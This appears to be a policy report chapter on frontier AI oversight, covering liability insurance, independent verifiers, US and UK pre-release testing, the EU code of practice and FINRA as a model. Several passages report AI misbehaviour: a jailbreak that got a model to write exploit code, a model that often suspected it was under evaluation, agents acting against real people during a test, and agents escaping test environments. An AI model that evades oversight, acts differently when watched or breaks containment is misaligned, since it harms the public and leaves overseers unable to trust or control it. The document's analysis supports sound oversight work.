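Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $1 billion of insurance, and each year there is a 2% chance of a claim for the full amount. The insurer has to charge at least $20 million a year to cover its expected losses. If a $3 million precaution cuts the chance to 1.2%, the insurer can lower the premium by $8 million, so the developer has a good reason to take it. A lenient insurer that charged only $5 million would lose $15 million a year on average.

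Insurers can also inspect their customers, require safety measures and refuse to pay if a customer was reckless. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of nuclear power, where insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation and a government report had estimated one for every 20,000. The insurers turned out to be about right. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks but finished the research before joining it.

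#### Harms too large to insure

An insurer has no financial reason to care about damage above its policy limit. Suppose a precaution reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, it prevents $1 billion of harm a year but saves an insurer with a $1 billion limit only $1 million. The premium would therefore give the developer almost no reason to pay for the precaution.

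Other sources of money could raise the limit. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, under which investors put up money in advance, collect regular payments, and lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Trout (2024) proposed that developers pay the government for protection at a price that reflects their risk. He noted that governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster either.

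#### Scarce data

Insurers have few past AI losses to calculate premiums from. Trout replies that this is true of every new risk, and that testers can attack a live AI model far more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests making insurers price imaginary AI disasters, as the federal government already requires for terrorist attacks. This would make insurers think about the danger, but they still wouldn't know whether their estimates were right.

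Careless insurers could also survive for years. With a 2% yearly chance of a claim, an insurer has about a 90% chance of collecting five years of premiums without paying a claim. Regulators would have to make sure that insurers kept enough money in reserve, and they would need their own estimate of the risk to do that.

#### Insurers' retreat from AI

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Other insurers see an opportunity. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that HSB, part of Munich Re, has started selling AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized businesses. But insuring a shop that uses a chatbot is a far smaller commitment than insuring its developer, and Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already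 can't buy enough insurance.

If no insurer would sell the required cover, the law would in effect ban frontier development. A legislature could avoid this by requiring only as much insurance as the market offers, as the SAFETY Act does for anti-terrorism products, but then the required amount might be too low to change much. The legislature could also force insurers to share the risk in a common pool.

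Large developers might try to insure themselves. Google and Microsoft already own subsidiaries that insure their parent companies, so the law would have to stop developers from meeting the requirement that way. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to police the others. Dattani (2026) also supports a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, and expects its members to review each other's incidents and share safety research. But a handful of developers who own their insurer might agree to go easy on each other.

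Insurance also depends on victims being able to sue. Under Ball's liability shield, developers would have far fewer claims to insure, and premiums would barely reflect how much harm their models did. Even without a shield, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to prevent harm. Trout describes insurers' lawyers stopping investigators from sharing their findings with companies hit by cyberattacks, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

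### How supporters of IVOs reply

Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers need IVOs because they have no trusted outside source of information about catastrophic risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this some support. It says insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. It also warns that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price AI risk until governments make clear who is liable for what.

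They reply to the conflict-of-interest objection that IVOs would design and run their own tests, and that the government could revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence. Fathom expects competing verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. That could work for fraud but not for rare catastrophes, as in Hadfield's regulatory market. The FRONTIER Act's rule that IVOs report to the government and the developer at the same time is useful, but Gujarat's auditors also sent their reports to the regulator, and many of those reports were false.

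Insurers' need for independent information is a good reason to have IVOs, but it isn't a reason to let developers choose them. An insurer with its own money at risk could choose the IVO and add the cost to the premium. Until such insurance exists, the under secretary could assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers, which would answer much of Weil's objection while keeping independent verification.

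## Testing and rule-writing that companies already share with governments

American and British officials already test frontier models before release. Taxpayers fund the tests, so the testers don't risk losing fees by being strict. In Europe, developers helped shape a code of practice for their models, and most large developers signed it. None of these governments offers protection from lawsuits in return, so the arrangements are evidence on whether developers need that protection before they cooperate.

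### What the American and British testers do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, is the American government's main tester of commercial models. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

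Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. This matters because a model that refuses to help break into a bank's computers may still be able to do so, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials could use secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private IVO might not have.

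Outside testers without such agreements get much less access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The model refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An IVO with only a customer's access would have had the same problem.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its work covers hacking, chemistry and biology, among other subjects. The UK government says that the institute tests models before and after release and that developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

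The developer and government officials see the test results, but the public sees only the few reports that the institutes publish. Experts from several American agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations. Neither institute can order a developer to delay a release. NIST describes its agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a developer with a bad result can fix the model or release it as it is.

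### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The two institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, published the results of one of their joint tests in December 2024 as *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI gave them access to o1, an early reasoning model, for a limited period before releasing it on 5 December. The institutes tested its abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

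The American institute used 40 publicly available security challenges for the hacking test. The model o1 solved 18 (45%), while the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). O1 solved every challenge that any earlier model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

That is decent but not conclusive evidence of an improvement. Only four challenges separated o1 from the best earlier model. If the two models were equally good and equally likely to win each of those four, o1 would win all four one time in 16.

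The report appeared on 18 December, 13 days after the release. It warned that the institutes had worked with limited time and resources, and it set no pass mark. An IVO would have had to decide whether a model that solves 18 of these challenges is safe enough to certify. CAISI and its British counterpart have mostly not had to make that decision, which may partly explain why developers find them easy to work with.

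### How Washington delayed new models in 2026

By 2026 frontier models had become much better at hacking, which alarmed officials. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary scheme to give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing. But within the month the government had restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

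Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

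The government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and it had a commercial interest in putting the model back on sale.

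Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, although the filter also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks offline.

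OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The company had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect to be limited at launch to around 20 partners, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sources told Tom's Hardware that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval.

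The administration lifted the limits on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI clearance, saying it didn't need any. That may be correct under the executive order, but a company that had just seen its main rival lose two models would have found the request hard to refuse.

The delay may have done some good. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with officials and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". It isn't clear how much safer the changes made the model.

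#### Why the companies objected

Both companies thought the restrictions were excessive for the problems officials had found, and industry leaders complained that the government was acting ad hoc, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the standard applied to everyone. It also objected to the procedure, because the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had at that point described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic wanted such decisions to follow a statute with a fair and transparent process.

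OpenAI accepted the limited release as a temporary step but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. It argued that the limits kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computers against attack.

The complaint about procedure seems stronger than the one about severity. Officials had some reason to act before they knew how serious the problem was. They had learned of a way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic itself said the model shared its underlying abilities with one better at hacking than nearly all human experts. But a developer can't design a model to meet a standard that nobody has written down. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Ball, a former adviser to the administration who had become a vocal critic of it, called the result an "informal" licensing regime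 with no consistent rules. Other critics pointed out that a company had no way to appeal.

The voluntary framework was supposed to make the process more predictable. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished it by the August deadline. The White House still hadn't published it by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The level of hacking ability that brings a model under the framework is classified.

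The director of the National Security Agency both sets that level and decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch their mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres run by organisations such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, which already reviews products under the SAFETY Act. These centres don't depend on developers for money, so this would also address Weil's objection to letting developers hire their own examiners.

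### What government testers can miss

Government testers still depend on developers for access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The episode shows that a voluntary arrangement can easily stop even when neither the tester nor the developer wants it to.

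Testers also rely on what a developer's employees will tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

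Outsiders can't easily judge which account is right, but an access agreement could at least specify in advance what employees may tell an evaluator and protect those who stay within those limits. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to a developer's staff but wouldn't protect whistleblowers.

Testers also have little time. Before Fable 5's launch, the American government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. They found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, but Amazon's narrower one led to a recall three days after the launch. A few teams can't try everything that the public will. If a jailbreak works once in 100,000 varied attempts, testers who make 10,000 attempts have less than a 10% chance of finding it. A million users who each make one attempt would find it about ten times.

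A test also applies only to the version tested. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a different filter from the one testers had attacked before the launch. CAISI tested the new filter because the government was deciding whether to lift a ban, but it could hardly test every routine update. Anthropic has promised to send officials the new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, but it has not promised to send every new version of a model.

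Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In the research behind the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it thinks nobody is checking.

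Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking evaluations. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it could resume most of its testing by 1 October. Any law that sets containment rules for developers should therefore also apply them to IVOs and government testers.

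### The EU's code of practice

Europe has gone beyond testing and involved developers in writing rules. The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model sold in Europe to document it and to have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, but developers that don't sign the code must still obey the Act.

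Thirteen independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the open letter praising California's SB 813. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and other interested parties contributed, and model developers had their own workshops with the drafters. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

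The drafts narrowed the list of risks that every developer of the most capable models had to assess. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. The final code names four compulsory ones:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

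Campaigners blamed industry lobbying for the change, but a shorter list is also easier to test for, which may be part of the explanation. The drafters were deciding which harms matter. IVOs would do the same under some of the American schemes, probably with far less public scrutiny.

The code generally requires independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, but it lets the developer choose them, which is also the main weakness of the American IVO schemes. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while good evaluators are scarce.

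#### What signing earns

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while developers that don't sign must explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Signing does not protect a developer from lawsuits by injured people.

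This was enough to get most large Western developers to sign. In August 2025 the Commission listed about two dozen signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal had few consequences for it at first, because the Commission couldn't enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion,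 about four times what one violation lasting a year could cost under the FRONTIER Act.

Signing the code evidently doesn't protect a company from investigation. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by agents under test, such as the one at Hugging Face.

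Another article in The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), says some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act doesn't apply to the stage of development at which some of the worst known incidents happened.

### Whether developers need legal protection to cooperate

Developers will cooperate to some extent without a liability shield. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to CAISI's tests in 2024, when they had little reason to expect a ban on their models if they refused. They probably valued the free expertise and the reputation for being responsible, and may have hoped to influence later rules.

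The cooperation since June 2026 is harder to interpret, because developers now have more to fear from the government. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that the new voluntary review may be close to compulsory in practice. If a model brings in $10 million a day, losing it for 19 days, roughly as long as Fable 5 was offline, would cost $190 million in revenue. The developer in the earlier examples expected to pay only $20 million a year in liability, so it would gain far more from avoiding one suspension than from several years of complete immunity. A legislature could offer developers the clear release rules they have asked for without taking anything away from injured people.

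But the testing agreements require less of developers than an IVO would. CAISI doesn't issue a certificate that it can later withdraw, and most of its results stay private. Under the executive order, the government also promises confidentiality for models that developers share, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). A plaintiff could use an IVO's published report as evidence, so a developer that welcomes confidential testing might still refuse a public audit unless the law required it or provided a benefit in return.

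Private reports would remove some of that risk, but customers and injured people would learn less. Europe instead deals with reluctant developers by making the underlying duties compulsory and giving those that sign the code an easier way to show they comply. Meta could refuse to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it. An American legislature could likewise require large developers to control certain risks, let them use an IVO's assessment as evidence for the regulator, and leave injured people free to sue.

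## FINRA: how a self-regulatory organisation works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), filed with the Supreme Court, describes it as a private corporation. Almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public must belong to it, so FINRA has never had to reward firms for joining. Several plans for frontier AI copy FINRA, and Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper on whether the courts would allow that.

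FINRA membership allows a firm to trade but does not protect it from customers' claims. Suppose a broker puts a pensioner's $50,000 into a risky fund he told her was safe, and she loses it all. She can claim the full $50,000 from his firm, even if FINRA examined the firm a month earlier and found nothing wrong. She will probably have to go to arbitration, which FINRA runs, instead of court, because most brokers' contracts require it.

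People can't sue FINRA for a careless examination, because courts have given it immunity for its regulatory work. The FRONTIER Act would similarly protect IVOs but not developers.

### Who runs it and who pays

In the mid-2020s FINRA had about 3,200 member firms, which employed more than 600,000 brokers. It had about 4,000 staff and spent roughly $1.5 billion a year. Most of its funding comes from fees based on each firm's income, trading and number of brokers. FINRA also collects fines, but it keeps them separate from its operating budget so that staff salaries don't depend on them.

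FINRA's board has about two dozen members, and those from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside. Ten seats are for the industry, and member firms elect seven of them: three for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones.

Outsiders gained much of this influence after a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. A customer who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid at least $125 extra. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises these bodies, found that the association had failed to police the dealers who dominated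 it. The association had to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board and spend more on enforcement.

### One rule, from draft to approval

FINRA's Rule 4111 deals with firms that have far more misconduct on their records than similar firms do. FINRA can make such a firm set aside money that it can't withdraw without permission, partly so that customers who win arbitration cases get paid. The rule became binding in five steps:

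1. In May 2019 FINRA published a draft and asked for comments.
2. It revised the draft and filed it with the SEC in November 2020.
3. The SEC published the proposal and took comments of its own.
4. The SEC approved an amended version at the end of July 2021.
5. The rule took effect on 1 January 2022.

The whole process took 32 months, including 18 that FINRA spent on the rule before filing it. Once the SEC has published a proposal, it can take up to about eight months to decide. One attraction of MROs is that they could rewrite their tests within weeks, which is much harder if an agency must approve each change. A legislature could set tighter deadlines than the SEC's, though. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which supervises a similar private body for horseracing, has 60 days to decide.

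The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative, a power that proved very important in the courts.

### One disciplinary case

FINRA's examiners visit firms, demand records and question staff. If they find a serious violation, FINRA's lawyers can bring charges before a panel of a FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry. Most firms settle. A firm that fights and loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

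In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, of misusing customers' money, including by charging them $5,000 a month to keep an account. Alpine contested the charges, and in 2022 a panel ordered its expulsion. Alpine appealed, which put the expulsion on hold. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of continuing to break the rules and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled it before any SEC review.

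Alpine sued, and on 22 November 2024 an appeals court in Washington, D.C. stopped the fast expulsion. According to Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, FINRA may not expel Alpine until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review has passed. The legal blog Notice & Comment explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because expulsion would close Alpine's securities business, which a later review couldn't undo.

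Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* reports that one judge would have gone further, objecting that the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, so the ruling stands and FINRA's ordinary work continues much as before. Others have also challenged FINRA on constitutional grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues*.

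### Why the Constitution limits private regulators

The US Constitution gives federal power to Congress, the president and the courts, so Congress can't simply hand it to a private company. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help an agency as long as the agency stays in charge. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes the test as whether an accountable agency keeps the final authority to approve, reject or change what the private body does.

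The Supreme Court applied the rule to coal in 1940. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The court allowed this because the commission made the final decision, as the government's lawyers recount in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 the court also let a private company calculate how much telephone companies must pay into a federal subsidy fund. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic", and its figures took effect only if the Federal Communications Commission agreed.

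FINRA's members sign a contract to obey it, and the law review article *Between Contract and Command* argues that critics overlook this contractual side. But a broker who refuses to sign can't work with the public, so members' consent is weak evidence that FINRA operates without government power.

### The horseracing cases

In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and track safety in thoroughbred racing. Five of its nine board members come from outside the industry. Its structure is much like FINRA's, but a weaker agency oversees it.

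At first the FTC could reject the authority's rules only if they conflicted with the law or with existing rules. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in November 2022 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to rewrite the authority's rules. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that all three appeals courts that have considered the rule-making powers now accept them.

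They disagree about enforcement. The authority can investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without asking the FTC first. In one case its investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had forgotten in his trailer. He had bought it before the ban and hadn't tried to use it on a horse, but he was fined $5,000 and couldn't practise for 14 months. Penalties like these take effect at once unless an FTC judge or the commission pauses them.

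In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down these enforcement powers in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. Judge Duncan (2026) compared the scheme to a city that lets private car enthusiasts pull drivers over and ticket them, with the police reviewing the fines later. He argued that everybody would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can write rules for how the authority conducts its investigations, and can reconsider any penalty from scratch. Sauer and colleagues defend this view with the example of a jockey whom the authority punishes for whipping a horse too often. The FTC can watch the same video of the race that the authority watched and decide for itself. FTC review works well for a penalty that waits for the FTC's decision,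 but less well for a search, which nobody can undo, or for a ban that has already cost someone a season's income.

Duncan also compared the FTC's powers with the SEC's.

| Power over the private body | SEC and FINRA | FTC and the horseracing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite its rules | Yes | Yes, since the 2022 amendment |
| Review its penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate violations itself | Yes | No |
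| Sue violators in court | Only the SEC can | Only the authority can |
| Remove its board members | Yes, for cause | No |
| End its role as regulator | Yes | No |

The Fifth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether FINRA itself is constitutional. It also put its ruling on hold, so the authority can keep operating in most of the region. In August 2026 the federal government and the authority asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. A group of states led by Oklahoma had already asked the Court to hear their own case. The Supreme Court set aside the Eighth Circuit's 2024 decision upholding the scheme, so the Eighth Circuit has to reconsider it.

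### What a lawful body would need

Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, the safest design for a compulsory AI body lets an agency change every rule before it binds anyone and review every serious penalty before it takes effect. The agency should also be able to investigate developers itself, stop an investigation by the private body, and replace that body. Current law may not require all of this; the Alpine ruling, for instance, concerned only expulsion.

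Review before punishment can be too slow in an emergency. If the body discovers that a model gives useful help with biological weapons, it can't wait years for appeals, as FINRA has with Alpine. It could instead send its evidence to the agency, which could order the model's withdrawal the same day. The developer could then challenge the order in court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work much like this. The agency would need experts on call who could judge the evidence within hours.

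More government control can create another legal problem. If the government creates a private body and chooses its directors, the body may count as part of the government, and its directors may then fall under the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers. The Fifth Circuit found that the horseracing authority was private partly because the government doesn't appoint its directors. Berry argued in a December 2026 post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, that directors who hold government power must be appointed like federal officers even if the body is private. An AI body could avoid much of the risk by having its directors appointed that way from the start, but it would then look a lot like an ordinary agency.

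Voluntary IVOs face less legal risk, because a developer that loses a certificate can still sell its models. Ball's liability shield is harder to defend, because a private certifier's decision would take away an injured person's right to sue without their consent. Under the SAFETY Act, by contrast, a government department decides which sellers get protection. A state scheme would have to comply with the state's own constitution, and states differ in how much power they let private bodies hold.

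### FINRA's record

In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, argues for copying FINRA. Gruver credits self-regulation with helping American capital markets outgrow Europe's, and thinks strong legal guardrails can stop a self-regulatory body from becoming a cartel. The comparison with Europe is weak evidence, since the two economies differ in many other ways, such as how people save for retirement. The Nasdaq scandal shows that the danger of a cartel is real, but also that a determined SEC can act against it.

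The best measurements of brokers' behaviour come from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), in which Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted, among other things, customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award, penalties from regulators, and dismissals over alleged misconduct.

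About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. About a third of the offenders had offended more than once. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

About half of advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Misconduct was also more common in places with many elderly or less educated people, who may be less likely to look up an adviser's record.

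These numbers are bad for a regulator that can ban people, but they don't show that a government agency would have done better, because there is no similar group of brokers without FINRA to compare them with. Some settled complaints were probably unfounded, and other misconduct was never discovered. FINRA also deserves some credit for the study, because the data came from its public database of brokers' records.

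FINRA's worst failures involved large frauds. In 2009, a committee set up by its board reported that at least five sources had warned FINRA between 2003 and 2005 about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's brokerage. The certificates were part of a $7 billion fraud. FINRA was slow to act partly because its staff weren't sure that certificates from an offshore bank fell within its powers. The SEC, a government agency, hardly did better, as its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997.

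An AI body could make a similar mistake. If its rules covered only models on sale, its staff might ignore a warning about an unreleased model in a badly isolated test environment, like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026.

#### Lessons from financial crises

Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury for financial institutions, argues against relying on self-regulation alone in his September 2026 article for the Roosevelt Institute, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*.

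The 2008 crisis gives this argument a good deal of support. According to Cornell Policy Review's *The Perils of Self-Regulation*, financial companies had assured regulators that they were managing complicated products such as credit default swaps well. From 2004 the SEC had also let the largest investment banks choose whether it would supervise their whole business. By September 2008 Bear Stearns had nearly collapsed, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then ended the programme and said it was clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

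That was voluntary supervision by a government agency, so it is stronger evidence against schemes that developers can leave than against FINRA, though some banks under compulsory supervision also failed. FINRA's main job is to stop brokers from cheating customers, and it has no mandate to keep the financial system stable. A firm can treat every customer honestly and still take risks that bring down other firms. An AI body that was good at reducing fraud and bad medical advice might likewise do little to prevent a catastrophe, and legislators could wrongly assume that it was addressing that risk.

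### Does frontier AI have what FINRA needs?

Part of what an AI version of FINRA would need already exists. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates some work on managing risks, according to Lawfare. The forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Congress could supply these, but would find it harder to recreate the conditions that FINRA works in.

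FINRA has thousands of members. If one average-sized firm leaves, FINRA loses about 0.03% of its membership, and the firm's customers can easily find another broker. If a body for five equal-sized AI developers expelled one of them, it would lose a fifth of its income, and millions of people might lose a product they use every day, so its threat to expel a developer would be much less believable. Industry members of a disciplinary panel would also be judging a direct rival, or a company that might sit on a panel judging them the next year.

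Even sharing the costs could be difficult. The horseracing authority charged racetracks partly according to their prize money until April 2026, when a court rejected the formula in a case brought by Churchill Downs, which had been billed about $2 million. AI developers would probably argue over whether to base fees on revenue, computing power or the number of models.

The small number of developers would, however, make it easier to satisfy the courts. The SEC can't watch every FINRA investigation of 3,200 firms, but an agency could follow every important case against five developers.

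FINRA also works under the SEC, which has regulated securities since the 1930s and employs thousands of people, including staff who can recognise a bad rule if FINRA proposes one. CAISI has useful experience of testing models, but it has no power to approve rules or punish anyone. The FTC's supervision of horseracing is probably a closer comparison for a new AI body, at least in the early years, because the FTC had little experience of horseracing when it started overseeing it.

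FINRA's settled rules may be the hardest part to copy for AI. Brokers and regulators have had decades to work out what counts as stealing from a customer or recommending an unsuitable investment, and an examiner can usually check the records. Nobody has worked out how many failed attempts to break an AI model's safeguards are enough to call it safe. INSEAD Knowledge points out that financial regulators at least understand the types of risk their industry faces, and that the knowledge gap between regulators and companies is wider in AI.

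An AI body could start with duties that are easier to check, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours, keeping copies of tested models and isolating dangerous tests from the internet. An examiner could verify these much as FINRA's examiners check a broker's books. The body could add limits on what models may do as model testing improves. Until then, some of its rules would be clear but only loosely connected to the worst risks.

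## The proposed US standards body for frontier AI

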